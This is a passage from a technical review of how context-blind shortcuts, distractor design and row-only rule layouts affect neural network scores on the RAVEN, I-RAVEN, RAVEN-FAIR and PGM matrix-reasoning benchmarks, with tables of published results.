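The claim about the dataset is right, as the 17.2% shows. The claim about single items is weaker, because it depends on what the solver knows. Someone who has never seen an answer set has no reason to prefer the central candidate, but someone who knows the procedure can choose it and have better than a one-in-eight chance on the first problem. A network trained on 42,000 answer sets has the same advantage on every test problem, so items that are valid only for newcomers are of little use in a machine-learning benchmark.

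### Whether good distractors have to leak

The trade-off that Yang and Kunda describe implies that distractors can't be hard to eliminate without giving a blind solver some help. Benny and colleagues make a similar argument, and their experiments with four kinds of distractor seem to support it:

| Distractors | Blind ResNet | ResNet with the matrix, scoring each candidate separately |
|---|---|---|
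| RAVEN | 80.2% | 40.4% |
| RAVEN-FAIR | 17.2% | 58.4% |
| Random, same layout | 13.1% | 82.9% |
| Random, any layout | 13.5% | 94.4% |

A network that scores each candidate separately can't compare them, so the last column measures how hard the distractors are to eliminate. Random distractors leak little information about the answer, but they make the problems easy. RAVEN's distractors are the hardest to eliminate and leak the most, and RAVEN-FAIR's are in between.

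I-RAVEN's cube shows that this isn't always true. Its distractors differ from the correct panel on an average of 12/7, or about 1.7, attributes, compared with 1 in RAVEN. In RAVEN-FAIR the average distractor is about two changes away from the correct panel, but repeated changes to the same attribute make at most one difference. If three attributes can change, the average is about 1.6 differences. By this measure I-RAVEN's distractors are about as close to the correct panel as RAVEN-FAIR's, yet comparing I-RAVEN's answer panels with one another doesn't reveal which is correct.

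The scores of networks given the matrix also show no sign that I-RAVEN balanced its answer sets by using easy distractors. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list 44.3% on I-RAVEN for a ResNet that scores candidates separately, close to the 40.4% on RAVEN and well below the 58.4% on RAVEN-FAIR. The comparison is rough because the networks and training differ.

A distractor is hard when it resembles the correct panel. A blind solver beats chance only if the correct panel resembles the distractors more, or less, than they resemble one another. A test designer can make distractors similar to the correct panel without creating this imbalance, so a blind score above chance is an avoidable defect, though it may be small enough to tolerate.

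### What partial knowledge of the rules is worth

The cube does have a cost, which appears when a solver knows some of the rules but not all of them. Each attribute has only two values in the answer set, so each rule that the solver knows removes half of the remaining candidates. RAVEN's distractors are harder to remove. The table compares the cube with the RAVEN answer set shown earlier for the worked example, for a solver who uses the rules and doesn't compare candidates:

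| Rules known | Left in the cube | Chance of guessing right | Left in the RAVEN set | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12.5% | 8 | 12.5% |
| One | 4 | 25% | 5 or 6 | 17–20% |
| Two | 2 | 50% | 3 or 4 | 25–33% |
| Three | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

A network that never learned the colour rule could thus get half of these problems right on I-RAVEN. A network that is moderately good at all three rules could score about the same. If it chooses correctly between the two values of each attribute with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it solves *a*³ of the problems, which is 51% when *a* = 0.8. Overall accuracy therefore can't distinguish this network from one that applies two rules perfectly and the third not at all.

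RAVEN-FAIR does not guarantee that a solver needs every rule. A rule is needed only if some distractor breaks that rule and no other. In the RAVEN-FAIR example above, the answer is the only square of size 4, so a solver who knows the rules for type and size can find it without the colour rule. This may partly explain why RAVEN-FAIR is easier than RAVEN for a network that scores candidates separately.

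An I-RAVEN answer set varies only three attributes, and a solver can identify them by comparing the candidates. It then needs only the rules that govern those three. In RAVEN's two-component layouts, each matrix follows eight rules. The seven one-attribute changes in a RAVEN answer set could test up to seven of them, but an I-RAVEN answer set never requires more than three.

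## What PGM's design changes and what still leaks

PGM's answer sets come from a different program and leak much less than RAVEN's. Barrett and colleagues' context-blind ResNet-50 scored 22.4% on PGM, and a similar network trained by Benny and colleagues scored 18.6%. Both scores are above the 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR and the 12.2% to 14.2% on I-RAVEN, but far below the 71.9% and 94.2% that a blind ResNet and a blind CoPINet reached on RAVEN. PGM's test set has 200,000 problems, so the standard error of a random guesser's score is below 0.1 percentage points, and luck can't explain either PGM score.

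### How the program builds a matrix

Each PGM rule is a triple of a relation, an object and an attribute. For example, [progression, shape, colour] means that the shade of the shapes rises from panel to panel. There are five relations:

- **Progression:** the value rises along the row or column.
- **OR:** the third panel contains everything found in either of the first two.
- **AND:** the third panel contains only what the first two share.
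- **XOR:** the third panel contains what appears in exactly one of the first two.
- **Consistent union:** the same three values recur in every row or column, in any order, like RAVEN's distribute three.

Only some combinations make sense. A progression on line type, for instance, has no meaning because line types have no order.

| Object and attribute | Possible values | Relations | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
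| Shape size | 10 sizes | all five | 5 |
| Shape colour | 10 shades | all five | 5 |
| Shape type | 7 shapes | all five | 5 |
| Shape number | 0 to 9 | progression, consistent union | 2 |
| Shape position | 9 places | OR, AND, XOR | 3 |
| Line colour | 10 shades | all five | 5 |
| Line type | 6 patterns | all except progression | 4 |

Yang and Kunda call their list of the triples a conjecture, because Barrett and colleagues (2018) say there are 29 without listing them. But the relations they permit for each attribute, shown in the table, do add up to 29.

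The program picks one to four triples for each problem, never combining a rule on number with a rule on position. For each triple, it chooses whether the rule runs along rows or columns, then samples values that obey it. It holds the remaining attributes constant or varies them at random as noise, checking that they don't accidentally form another rule. Finally, it renders the panels, with shapes on a 3×3 grid and any lines behind them.

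Pekar, Benny and Wolf (2020) point out in *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests* that two correct answers to a PGM problem can look completely different. Suppose the only triple is [OR, shape, position]. If the first panel of the last row has shapes in the top-left corner and the centre, and the second has shapes in the centre and the bottom-right corner, the ninth panel needs shapes in all three places, but they can be dark stars or pale circles.

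### What the definition implies about distractors

Barrett and colleagues don't describe how PGM's program makes the wrong answers, and Yang and Kunda note that neither the program nor its source code is public. Researchers can download the finished problems, but they have to infer the cause of any leak. PGM drew on Wang and Su's generator, which made each wrong answer by breaking a rule, so PGM's program may do the same.

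Only the correct answer can satisfy every rule, so when a problem has a single rule, all seven distractors must have a wrong value for the same attribute. Counting values fails in this case, which is rare in RAVEN but usual in PGM. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report an average of 1.37 rules per PGM problem, so at least 63% of the problems must have exactly one rule.

RAVEN's shortcut therefore can't be the main cause of PGM's leak, unless the program also clusters the noise attributes around the correct panel. A leak that depended on comparing several ruled attributes should have been weakest in single-rule problems, but Barrett and colleagues' blind network scored 23.6% on those, compared with 21.2% on problems with two rules, 22.1% with three and 23.5% with four.

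Single-rule problems do allow a different shortcut. The correct value can appear only once in the answer set, because a second candidate with that value would also be correct. Several candidates can share a wrong value if they differ in a noise attribute. A blind solver could therefore eliminate every candidate whose value appears more than once. In RAVEN, by contrast, the correct value is usually the most common one.

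Suppose an attribute has ten values and the program draws each of the seven wrong values independently from the other nine. A solver given the attribute that the rule governs, and picking at random among the values that appear only once, would be right 26% of the time. A real network would do worse because it would also have to identify that attribute.

### Which rules leak most

Barrett and colleagues break down the scores on single-rule problems by relation, attribute and object:

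| Rule involves | Blind ResNet | WReN, with the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 30.1% | 64.7% |
| Consistent union | 28.0% | 60.1% |
| XOR | 20.2% | 53.2% |
| AND | 17.2% | 63.2% |
| Progression | 15.7% | 55.4% |
| Type | 28.1% | 61.0% |
| Position | 27.5% | 77.3% |
| Colour | 18.7% | 58.9% |
| Number | 18.1% | 80.1% |
| Size | 16.3% | 26.4% |
| Lines | 27.5% | 78.3% |
| Shapes | 18.6% | 46.2% |

The Wild Relation Network (WReN) scores each candidate separately. Its figures are inconsistent, because it scored 68.5% on single-rule problems overall but at most 64.7% on any relation, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. Small differences in the table therefore shouldn't be given much weight.

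A preference for one answer position can't explain most of the blind ResNet's 30.1% on OR. The network takes the candidates in a fixed order, so in principle it could have gained by favouring one position, but this would help about equally with every relation, and it scored only 15.7% on progressions.

The repeated-value shortcut fits part of the pattern. If each candidate shows one type of line, the seven distractors have only five wrong types to share, so some must repeat. The shortcut therefore leaves the solver with at most five candidates and at least a 20% chance. Type is the attribute with the fewest values and the highest blind score, while size, number and colour have ten values each and score between 16.3% and 18.7%.

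Position doesn't fit this explanation, because nine places allow hundreds of arrangements, so repeats should be rare. The OR relation may be responsible. If two panels each fill half of the nine places at random, their union fills about three quarters, so the fullest candidate would often be correct. By the same reasoning, AND should leak through unusually empty panels. But the blind network scored only 17.2% on AND, so no single explanation fits the whole table.

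### Why 22.4% is only a lower bound

In Barrett and colleagues' results, the blind model's score depended heavily on training. In one experiment they also trained networks to predict each problem's rules, using twelve yes-or-no labels for the two objects, five attributes and five relations. Errors on these labels counted ten times as much as errors on the answer. With this extra task, WReN improved from 62.6% to 76.9%, but the blind ResNet fell from 22.4% to 13.5%.

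The answer sets hadn't changed, so they still contained whatever had let the blind network score 22.4%. The network never sees the matrix that the rules describe, and most of its training probably went into predicting those rules, which it could hardly do. If Barrett and colleagues had published only the 13.5% score, PGM would have looked almost free of leaks.

The other blind test also suggests that a single score can miss part of the leak. Benny and colleagues' blind network scored 18.6% on the full dataset, 33.8% on problems with rules only on lines and 14.7% on problems with rules only on shapes. Each subset makes up roughly a third of PGM, and the remaining third has rules on both. If one network had produced all three scores, it would have scored only about 7% on the remaining third, well below guessing. Benny and colleagues therefore probably trained separate networks on the two subsets.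 If so, the specialised networks together did better than the general one, since they would average 20.3% over the full dataset even with guessing on the remaining third.

Progressions could also contain a leak that neither network learned to use. A progression's last value can't be either of the two lowest levels and will often be a high one. If the program picked three of ten levels at random and put them in ascending order, the highest level would be correct in 30% of problems. If the distractors used seven of the other levels at random, a solver that always chose the highest candidate would score 36%. Barrett and colleagues' blind network scored 15.7%, so either the program chooses distractors that hide the bias or the network failed to learn it. Even WReN, which was given the matrix, scored only 26.4% on size, which shows that it had trouble distinguishing differences of this kind.

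Neither blind test would detect a shortcut that needs part of the hidden input. Feng and colleagues planted code words that created such shortcuts, and they also found one in real language data. When they gave a model the last noun of the first sentence along with the whole second sentence, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. A human reader could learn almost nothing from that noun about how the sentences relate. A matrix problem could have a similar weakness if one context panel is enough to eliminate several candidates.

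### How much of WReN's score the leak can explain

The matrix clearly helps on PGM, whereas on RAVEN a ResNet could do better without it. Barrett and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 42.0% on PGM with the matrix and 22.4% without it. A plain convolutional network scored 33.0% and an LSTM, which reads the panels in sequence, scored 35.8%. The Wild-ResNet, a ResNet that scores each candidate separately, reached 48.0%, and WReN reached 62.6%.

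The leak matters most for the weaker networks. The convolutional network scored 20.5 points above chance and the blind ResNet 9.9, so almost half of the convolutional network's advantage over guessing could come from the answer sets, although there is no evidence that it used them this way.

For WReN the leak makes less difference. Let *w* be its accuracy and *b* the accuracy of whatever it does when it can't work out the answer from the matrix. The share of problems it solves from the matrix is then

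*s* = (*w* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

If WReN guesses at random on the rest, *b* is 12.5% and *s* is 57%. If it does as well on the rest as the blind ResNet, *b* is 22.4% and *s* is 52%. The 52% estimate is probably too low, because WReN can't compare candidates with one another and so can't use the repeated-value shortcut. It could exploit only patterns within a single candidate, such as unusually full panels being correct more often.

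Comparing candidates doesn't seem to help networks much on PGM. Benny and colleagues' ResNet scored 41.1% when it took all eight candidates together and 48.9% when it evaluated them separately. On RAVEN, switching to separate evaluation lowered the score from 72.5% to 40.4%.

WReN's rule predictions also suggest that it used the matrix. The version trained to predict the rules chose the right answer 87.4% of the time when its predicted labels were correct and 34.8% when they were wrong. The relation mattered most, with 86.8% accuracy when WReN predicted it correctly and 32.1% when it didn't. Easier problems may raise accuracy on both the rules and the answers, so this doesn't prove that WReN chose its answers by applying the rules it predicted. But a network that relied mainly on the answer set probably wouldn't do so much better when it predicted the relation correctly.

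Without noise attributes, WReN's score rises from 62.6% to 78.3%. Barrett and colleagues don't report a blind score for the noise-free problems, which would help identify the leak. If the candidates in a single-rule problem differ only in the attribute governed by the rule, no value can repeat, because two candidates with the same value would be identical. If repeated values are the main cause of the leak, the blind score on these problems should therefore fall towards chance, 12.5%.

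### Eight generalisation regimes

PGM has eight versions, called regimes, each with its own training and test problems. In the neutral regime, both sets come from the same distribution. All the scores above are for this regime. In the other seven, every test problem contains something absent from the training problems.

| Regime | What is new in the test problems | Blind ResNet | WReN | Gap (points) |
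|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | new drawings only | 22.4% | 62.6% | 40.2 |
| Interpolation | odd-numbered levels of colour and size, after training on even ones | 18.4% | 64.4% | 46.0 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 40 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | 15.0% | 41.9% | 26.9 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 4 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | 12.7% | 27.2% | 14.5 |
| Held-out triples | 7 of the 29 triples | 11.6% | 19.0% | 7.4 |
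| Extrapolation | the upper half of the colours and sizes, after training on the lower half | 14.1% | 17.2% | 3.1 |
| Held-out line type | any rule on line type | 14.4% | 14.4% | 0.0 |
| Held-out shape colour | any rule on shape colour | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.0 |

The blind score falls in all seven of these regimes, which means much of what the blind network learned depends on particular values and rules. It scores 11.6% on held-out triples, about twelve standard errors below chance, so it must have learned a pattern that favored wrong answers in the new problems. These scores measure how well a shortcut carries over from training, and a blind network trained on the same distribution as the test problems might find a larger leak.

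Barrett and colleagues argue that a context-blind solution can't explain WReN's generalisation in four regimes: interpolation, attribute pairs, triple pairs and triples. They call WReN's scores there "far greater" than the blind network's.

The argument is convincing for interpolation. A blind network would have to more than triple its score to match WReN, and neither blind test suggests a leak that large. The known leak is also too small to explain the 26.9-point gap on triple pairs.

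WReN's 27.2% on attribute pairs shows that it used the matrix, but not necessarily that it combined the rules. Every problem in this regime has at least two rules, and the training set included each attribute but never the tested pair together. If a problem has two rules and each distractor breaks just one of them, with the seven distractors split as evenly as possible, a solver that applied only one rule would have to guess among four or five candidates. It would score 20% to 25%, not far below WReN. WReN's 41.9% on triple pairs is well above that range, so it is better evidence that the network combined familiar rules in new ways.

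"Far greater" is an exaggeration for held-out triples, where WReN scored 19.0%, only 6.5 points above chance. Some of these test problems also contain familiar rules, which could let WReN eliminate a few candidates even if it learned nothing about the new one. Srikanth and Rudinger similarly say that language models must use the whole input for real inference, but that using it doesn't prove they are making one.

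Barrett and colleagues don't extend their argument to the other three regimes. In extrapolation, a better blind network might close WReN's 3.1-point lead. With held-out line types, the two networks scored the same, so whatever the blind network learned from the answer sets could explain all of WReN's small advantage over guessing. With held-out shape colours, both scored exactly at chance, although WReN had reached 59.1% on validation problems with familiar rules. It had therefore learned to solve many problems without learning anything it could apply to the colour of shapes.

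## Rules that run only along rows

I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR kept RAVEN's matrices, so in all three datasets every rule runs along rows. A solver therefore doesn't have to work out each rule's direction, as it must in PGM. Unlike the answer-set shortcut, this regularity doesn't reveal the answer without the matrix.

In *RAVEN*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) generate one row from a set of rules and repeat this three times to fill the matrix. They say they followed a 1990 study of Raven's advanced test by Carpenter, Just and Shell, in which the rules ran along rows. Zhuo and Kankanhalli (2022), in *Effective Abstract Reasoning with Dual-Contrast Network*, cite the same study for the view that rules may run along rows or columns. Most designers of matrix problems have allowed both, and RAVEN's method is the only one limited to rows among the eight that Yang and colleagues tabulate.

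The Sandia generator, an earlier program that imitates Raven's standard test, applies rules along rows, columns and diagonals. Yang and Kunda report that when college students solved its problems, difficulty depended strongly on the direction of the rules, as well as on their number and kind. RAVEN's rules run only along rows, so it leaves out this source of difficulty.

### Knowing which attributes matter

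The attributes likely to matter in a RAVEN puzzle are also known in advance. According to Yang and colleagues, every attribute follows a rule except two noise attributes, orientation (rotation) and uniformity. Uniformity determines whether the objects in a layout must look alike. When it is off, their type, size and colour can vary freely. Uniformity makes no difference in the single-object layout, so a solver can rely on type, size and colour each following a rule there.

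In PGM, most attributes have no rule. RAVEN averages 6.29 rules per problem and PGM 1.37. Zhang, Gao and colleagues present this as an advantage of RAVEN and warn that PGM's large size and limited diversity might make model fitting look like reasoning. Their comparison counts rules, versions of rules and layouts, but not the directions in which rules run, which vary less in RAVEN than in PGM.

Finding several rules doesn't necessarily take a longer search than finding one. To find the rule in a single-rule PGM problem, a solver has to consider 29 triples in two directions, or 58 possibilities. RAVEN has eight versions of its four rules, because a progression can go up or down by one or two steps and arithmetic, which never applies to type, can add or subtract. In the single-object layout, a solver that takes the attributes one at a time therefore has to consider eight possibilities for size,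 eight for colour and six for type, or 22 in total for three rules. The total would be 44 if the rules could also run along columns.

Later datasets have kept the row-wise layout. *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (2024) extends I-RAVEN and adds a mesh of lines to some panels, but the rules in its example problems still run along rows.

### Networks built around rows and columns

WReN compares panels in pairs, although each rule relates three. Many later networks process panels in groups of three that their designers chose. The nine panels of a completed matrix form 84 possible groups of three, of which only six are rows or columns. The Logic Embedding Network (LEN), introduced in *Abstract Reasoning with Distracting Features*, applies one function to those six groups and another to the remaining 78, then adds the results.

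MRNet, the network that Benny and colleagues published with RAVEN-FAIR, uses only the six. It passes each row and column through the same small network to get a list of features, and then measures how much the rows differ. If a feature has the values *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ in the three rows, the measure is

(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₂ − *x*₃)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₁)².

This is zero when all three rows have the same value. MRNet does the same for the columns and adds the two results. The design therefore assumes that the panels in a row belong together and that all three rows follow the same rule.

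The Stratified Rule-Aware Network (SRAN), which Hu and colleagues published with I-RAVEN, makes the same assumptions in another way. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, SRAN represents pairs of rows and, optionally, pairs of columns. Training makes the representation of the first two rows similar to those of pairs that include the correctly completed third row, and dissimilar to those of pairs that include a wrongly completed one.

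Zhuo and Kankanhalli's Dual-Contrast Network (DCNet) computes features for the completed third row and subtracts the average of the first two rows' features. It does the same for columns, using the same weights. A second module then compares the eight candidates with one another, much as CoPINet does. Removing the row and column comparison lowered accuracy on RAVEN by only 0.84 points, from 93.58% to 92.74%, while removing the candidate comparison lowered it to 36.47%. On PGM the losses were much closer, at 5.12 and 10.81 points. RAVEN's answer-set shortcut probably explains the difference, since a network that can find the answer by comparing candidates gains little from comparing rows. The row and column layout is worth more than 0.84 points, though, because the reduced network still processed the panels in rows and columns.

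All four networks treat rows and columns alike. The network in *Multi-Granularity Modularized Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2020) is closer to RAVEN's design. It has one level for single panels, one for rows and one for the whole matrix, but none for columns. The paper justifies the row level by the fact that RAVEN applies the same rules to each row.

### Learning from rows without the answers

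Some methods, such as Noisy Contrast and Decentralization (NCD), described by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, rely on the layout so heavily that they can train without the correct answers. For each problem, NCD takes the two complete rows of the matrix and makes eight versions of the third row, each completed with a different candidate answer. It trains a network to tell the two given rows from the eight completed ones. To answer a problem, it scores the eight completed rows and picks the candidate whose row looks most like a given one.

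This works because one of the eight rows that NCD labels "completed" has, in effect, the wrong label. The correctly completed row obeys the rules just as the two given rows do, while the other seven break a rule. Each problem thus has three rows that obey the rules, two of which carry the label "given". If the network can distinguish only rows that obey the rules from rows that don't, its best estimate of the probability that a row is given is 2/3 for the first kind and zero for the second. The correct candidate therefore gets the highest score, although no label marks it as correct.

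A solver still has to compare rows, though. In the worked example, the third row begins with sizes 2 and 3, and the correct size is 4. A candidate of size 5 would also complete the row under an arithmetic rule, because 2 + 3 = 5. Only the other rows show that the rule is a progression. The solver also needs those rows to work out which three shapes recur.

Another label-free method, the Pairwise Relations Discriminator (PRD), compares rows. It treats the first two rows of a problem as a matching pair, and makes mismatched pairs by combining rows from different problems or by replacing a row's last panel. To answer a problem, it picks the candidate whose completed row is, on average, most similar to the first two.

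Małkiński and Mańdziuk list these scores, with two networks that did learn from labelled answers for comparison:

| Method | Answer labels in training | RAVEN | I-RAVEN | PGM, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCD | no | 37.0% | 48.2% | 47.6% |
| PRD | no | 50.7% | – | – |
| Wild-ResNet | yes | – | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| CoPINet | yes | 91.4% | 46.1% | 56.4% |

On I-RAVEN, NCD scored slightly higher than both networks trained with labels. Using the first two rows as examples of correct rows therefore helped NCD about as much as 42,000 marked answers helped those networks. NCD also reached 24.9% in PGM's extrapolation regime, the highest score for that regime in the survey.

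NCD scored lower on RAVEN than on I-RAVEN, while CoPINet scored higher on RAVEN. NCD's training never marks the correct candidate, so it doesn't teach the model that the candidate most like the others is correct. RAVEN's answer sets may even have lowered NCD's score, because their distractors are more similar to the correct panel than I-RAVEN's are.

The PGM score is harder to interpret. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe NCD only in terms of rows. If half of PGM's rules run along columns, a method that looked only at rows could solve about half of the single-rule problems and guess on the rest, for roughly 56% accuracy. NCD's 47.6% is compatible with such a method but doesn't show that NCD ignored the columns.

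### Task knowledge or bias

One view is that rows and columns are part of the task. Zhuo and Kankanhalli say that their network makes no assumptions about the hidden rules, and regard its comparisons of rows, columns and candidates as general properties of matrix problems. Sahu, Basioti and Pavlovic (2022), in *SAViR-T*, call grouping panels by row and column an inductive bias, an assumption built into a model to guide its learning. Their network also passes rows and columns through shared functions. Małkiński and Mańdziuk compare such designs to image networks that assume an object looks the same wherever it appears. They also cite MXGNet, a network that learns which groups of panels to use. Its designers found that single rows and columns were crucial.

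Researchers who test language models sometimes describe the layout of the rules in the prompt. The prompt in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes an instruction to look both horizontally and vertically, and a list of common rules, including constant values in a row and three values that each appear once per row. People who take Raven's test get no such list, but the human participants tested on the RAVEN dataset first practised on problems with only one non-constant rule.

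Mondal and colleagues object that the best networks generally depend on assumptions tailored to matrix problems, such as MRNet's grouping of panels into rows and columns, and they doubt that such networks would be useful elsewhere. Their own network, STSN, receives only the row and column number of each panel and has to learn how panels relate. It scored 95.7% on I-RAVEN and 98.2% on PGM's neutral regime, so a designer doesn't need to build the grouping in.

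That answers the objection to specialised networks, but I-RAVEN still has the regularity. A network that learns, from thousands of examples, that rules run along rows has the same advantage as one whose designer built that fact in.

It seems fair to tell a model that rules run along rows or columns, because this is true of most matrix tests and the model must still find the direction. The restriction to rows is a feature of RAVEN and the datasets derived from it. A high I-RAVEN score can therefore show that a model identifies relations within a row, but not that it can find the direction of a rule. STSN's PGM score is better evidence of that ability.

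### Transposing the matrix

A direct way to measure how much a model depends on the direction of the rules is to train it on I-RAVEN and test it on transposed matrices. Transposing moves the panel in row *i* and column *j* to row *j* and column *i* without changing the drawings inside the panels. The empty cell stays in the bottom-right corner and the same candidate remains correct, but every row-wise rule now runs along columns.

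A model that knows only row-wise rules wouldn't necessarily fall to chance, because some rules leave a usable pattern in the other direction:

| Original rule | Rows after transposing | Usable by a row-only solver? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same three values in the same order | usually, as a distribute-three rule |
| Distribute three | the same three values in different orders | yes |
| Progression | the same steps in each row, but not a regular progression | no |
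| Arithmetic | the third row is the sum or difference of the first two | no |

*A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) notes that distribute three also holds along columns in RAVEN. In the worked example, the transposed rows have sizes 1, 3, 2 and 2, 4, 3, which fit none of the four rules. A row-only solver could still work out the type and colour, which is enough to answer correctly half the time on I-RAVEN. An experimenter would therefore have to break the results down by rule.

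Transposing a matrix can't reveal that MRNet and DCNet depend on the layout. Both networks apply the same weights to rows and columns and add the results, so their scores stay exactly the same. Rearranging the panels so that each rule runs along a diagonal, counting diagonals that wrap around the edge, could expose this dependence. None of the groups of panels that these networks process would then contain all three panels of a rule.

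The transposition test would be useful for the Multi-Granularity network, which has no level for columns, and for STSN, which could have learned to favour rows. It would also affect the solver in *Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Xu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2023), which was built from hand-designed algebraic operations and object detectors and reached 93.2% on I-RAVEN by extracting patterns from rows. Xu and colleagues note that the same process can be applied to columns, but a row-only version would need that change to handle a transposed progression.

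There seem to be no published results for this test on RAVEN's matrices. Zhuo and Kankanhalli measured how well a network trained on one of RAVEN's seven spatial layouts handled the others, but the rules ran along rows throughout. Their table could be mistaken for a result of this test because its caption mentions training on a "row-wise configuration" and testing on "column-wise configurations". Those words refer to the rows and columns of the table, which list the layouts.

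## What a change of score between RAVEN and I-RAVEN shows

RAVEN and I-RAVEN contain the same matrices and differ only in their wrong answers. A much lower score on I-RAVEN therefore suggests that a network relied on RAVEN's answer-set shortcut. CoPINet, the best-known case, scored 91.4% on RAVEN and 46.1% on I-RAVEN, and it probably did rely on the shortcut. However, the comparison is not a direct test, because researchers usually train a new copy of the network for I-RAVEN, and because I-RAVEN's distractors are easier to eliminate for a solver that knows some of the rules.

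### Scoring candidates together or separately

A network can use the shortcut only if its score for each candidate depends on the other candidates. Let *M* be the context, *A* the answer set and *a* one of the candidates. A network that scores candidates separately computes *f*(*M*, *a*), and one that scores them jointly computes *f*(*M*, *a*, *A*). Both then pick the candidate with the highest score.

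In one RAVEN problem, the correct panel is a square of size 4 and shade 6, and a distractor is the same square in shade 9. In a second problem, the shade 9 square is correct and the shade 6 square is a distractor. With both matrices hidden, a network that scores candidates separately gives each square the same score in both problems. The higher-scoring square is a distractor in one of them, so the network gets that problem wrong. A network that scores candidates jointly can get both right, because shade 6 is the most common shade in the first answer set and shade 9 is the most common in the second.

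When the matrices are visible, a network that scores each square separately can also get both problems right, but only by relating each square to the matrix. It still has no information about which square the other candidates resemble.

Training usually compares the eight scores, raising the correct candidate's score and lowering the others, but this only adjusts the weights in *f*. Once training ends, the other candidates have no effect on a candidate's score.

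WReN and SCL score each candidate separately, while CoPINet and DCNet score them jointly, as can a ResNet that receives all sixteen panels at once. LEN is harder to classify. Pekar and colleagues group it with CoPINet as a network that considers all the answers at once, but Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe it as combining triples of panels with a summary of the eight context panels, which wouldn't require comparing candidates.

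Joint scoring is legitimate in itself. By comparing candidates, a solver can identify which attributes vary in the answer set and concentrate on the rules for those. In DCNet, Zhuo and Kankanhalli also argue that the wrong answers can be confusingly similar to the correct one, so a network that doesn't compare them would perform poorly. However, SCL scores 91.6% on RAVEN without this comparison, even though RAVEN's distractors are as similar to the correct answer as possible.

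### Scores on the two datasets

The table combines scores from Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey with later ones from Sahu and colleagues, who built the SAViR-T network. The scores date from 2019 to 2022, so they don't show what current models can do.

| Network | Candidates scored | RAVEN | I-RAVEN | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | jointly | 91.4% | 46.1% | −45.3 |
| DCNet | jointly | 93.6% | 49.4% | −44.2 |
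| LEN | unclear | 72.9% | 41.4% | −31.5 |
| ResNet-18 | jointly | 53.4% | 40.3% | −13.1 |
| LSTM | jointly | 13.1% | 18.9% | +5.8 |
| WReN | separately | 14.7% | 23.8% | +9.1 |
| SRAN | separately | 56.1% | 60.8% | +4.7 |
| SCL | separately | 91.6% | 95.0% | +3.4 |
| SAViR-T | separately | 94.0% | 98.1% | +4.1 |

People scored 84.4% on RAVEN, and Sahu and colleagues knew of no human score on I-RAVEN. MRNet scored 84.0% on RAVEN. The survey also lists a score of 86.8% for MRNet among the I-RAVEN results, but that score is for RAVEN-FAIR.

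The pattern fits the shortcut explanation well. All four networks that score candidates separately did better on I-RAVEN, and scores fell most for the two networks with a module built to compare candidates. The LSTM is an exception among the joint scorers. It reads all the panels in sequence, so it could have used the shortcut, but its RAVEN score is close to chance, which suggests that a network able to compare candidates doesn't always learn to do so.

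RAVEN-FAIR scores are less reliable. Sahu and colleagues list 91.4% for CoPINet, 78.3% for LEN and 72.5% for a ResNet, but all three numbers match scores published for the original RAVEN and were probably copied from the wrong column. If they were correct, they would mean that removing most of the shortcut had not lowered these networks' scores. Pekar and colleagues compared MRNet and their own network with three earlier ones on RAVEN-FAIR, and none of the three earlier networks scored above 51.0%.

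### Why some scores rise

Sahu and colleagues attribute the higher scores on I-RAVEN to its distractors, which they say differ from the correct panel in at least two attributes. Three of the seven actually differ in only one. But on average I-RAVEN's distractors differ in more attributes than RAVEN's do, so a model that knows only some of the rules can eliminate more of them.

A network that scores candidates separately, on a basis unrelated to the rules, also does well below chance on RAVEN. Suppose it gives every type, size and shade an arbitrary score and adds up the three for each candidate. The RAVEN answer set for the worked example contains three types, three sizes and four shades. The network picks the correct panel only if that panel has the highest-scoring value of each attribute, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/4, or about 3%. In I-RAVEN's set, with two values of each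 attribute, the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%, which is exactly chance.

This may explain why WReN scored below chance on some RAVEN layouts. Wu and colleagues report that it scored 28.6% and 28.3% on the two grids but only 7.5% for objects side by side and 6.3% for objects one above the other. With 2,000 test problems per layout, the last score is about eight standard errors below chance. WReN was trained on all the layouts together, so preferences that helped on the grids could have been arbitrary on other layouts. On I-RAVEN, its lowest score for any layout is 21.4%.

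WReN's overall rise is less certain than it looks in the table, because published RAVEN scores for it vary widely. A version trained with rule labels and with tags that mark each panel's position scored 34.0% on RAVEN. Sahu and colleagues compare the 23.8% on I-RAVEN with that score, which gives a fall of ten points instead of a rise of nine.

### What a fall shows

I-RAVEN's distractors are easier to eliminate than RAVEN's, so their difficulty can't explain a fall in score from RAVEN to I-RAVEN. A network that relied partly on the shortcut and partly on the rules would lose the benefit of the shortcut on I-RAVEN but gain more from the rules, so the change in its score would understate how much it had relied on the shortcut.

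Retraining is a bigger complication. When researchers train a new copy of a network on I-RAVEN, they keep the design and the matrices the same, but the copy may learn the rules because the shortcut is gone. Its score shows how well a network of that design performs after training on balanced answer sets. It doesn't show how the copy trained on RAVEN found its answers, because the two copies have different weights and may have learned different things.

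A network's score might also fall because I-RAVEN is harder to learn from. Scores depend heavily on training even when the answer sets stay balanced. Wu and colleagues trained a separate network on each I-RAVEN layout, which gave each network 6,000 training problems instead of 42,000. ResNet-18 averaged 14.5% this way, compared with 40.3% for a single network trained on all the layouts, and CoPINet averaged 38.6% with separate training. Małkiński and Mańdziuk's training method, combined with altered copies of the training images, raised CoPINet from 46.1% to 57.1% and SRAN from 60.8% to 73.3%.

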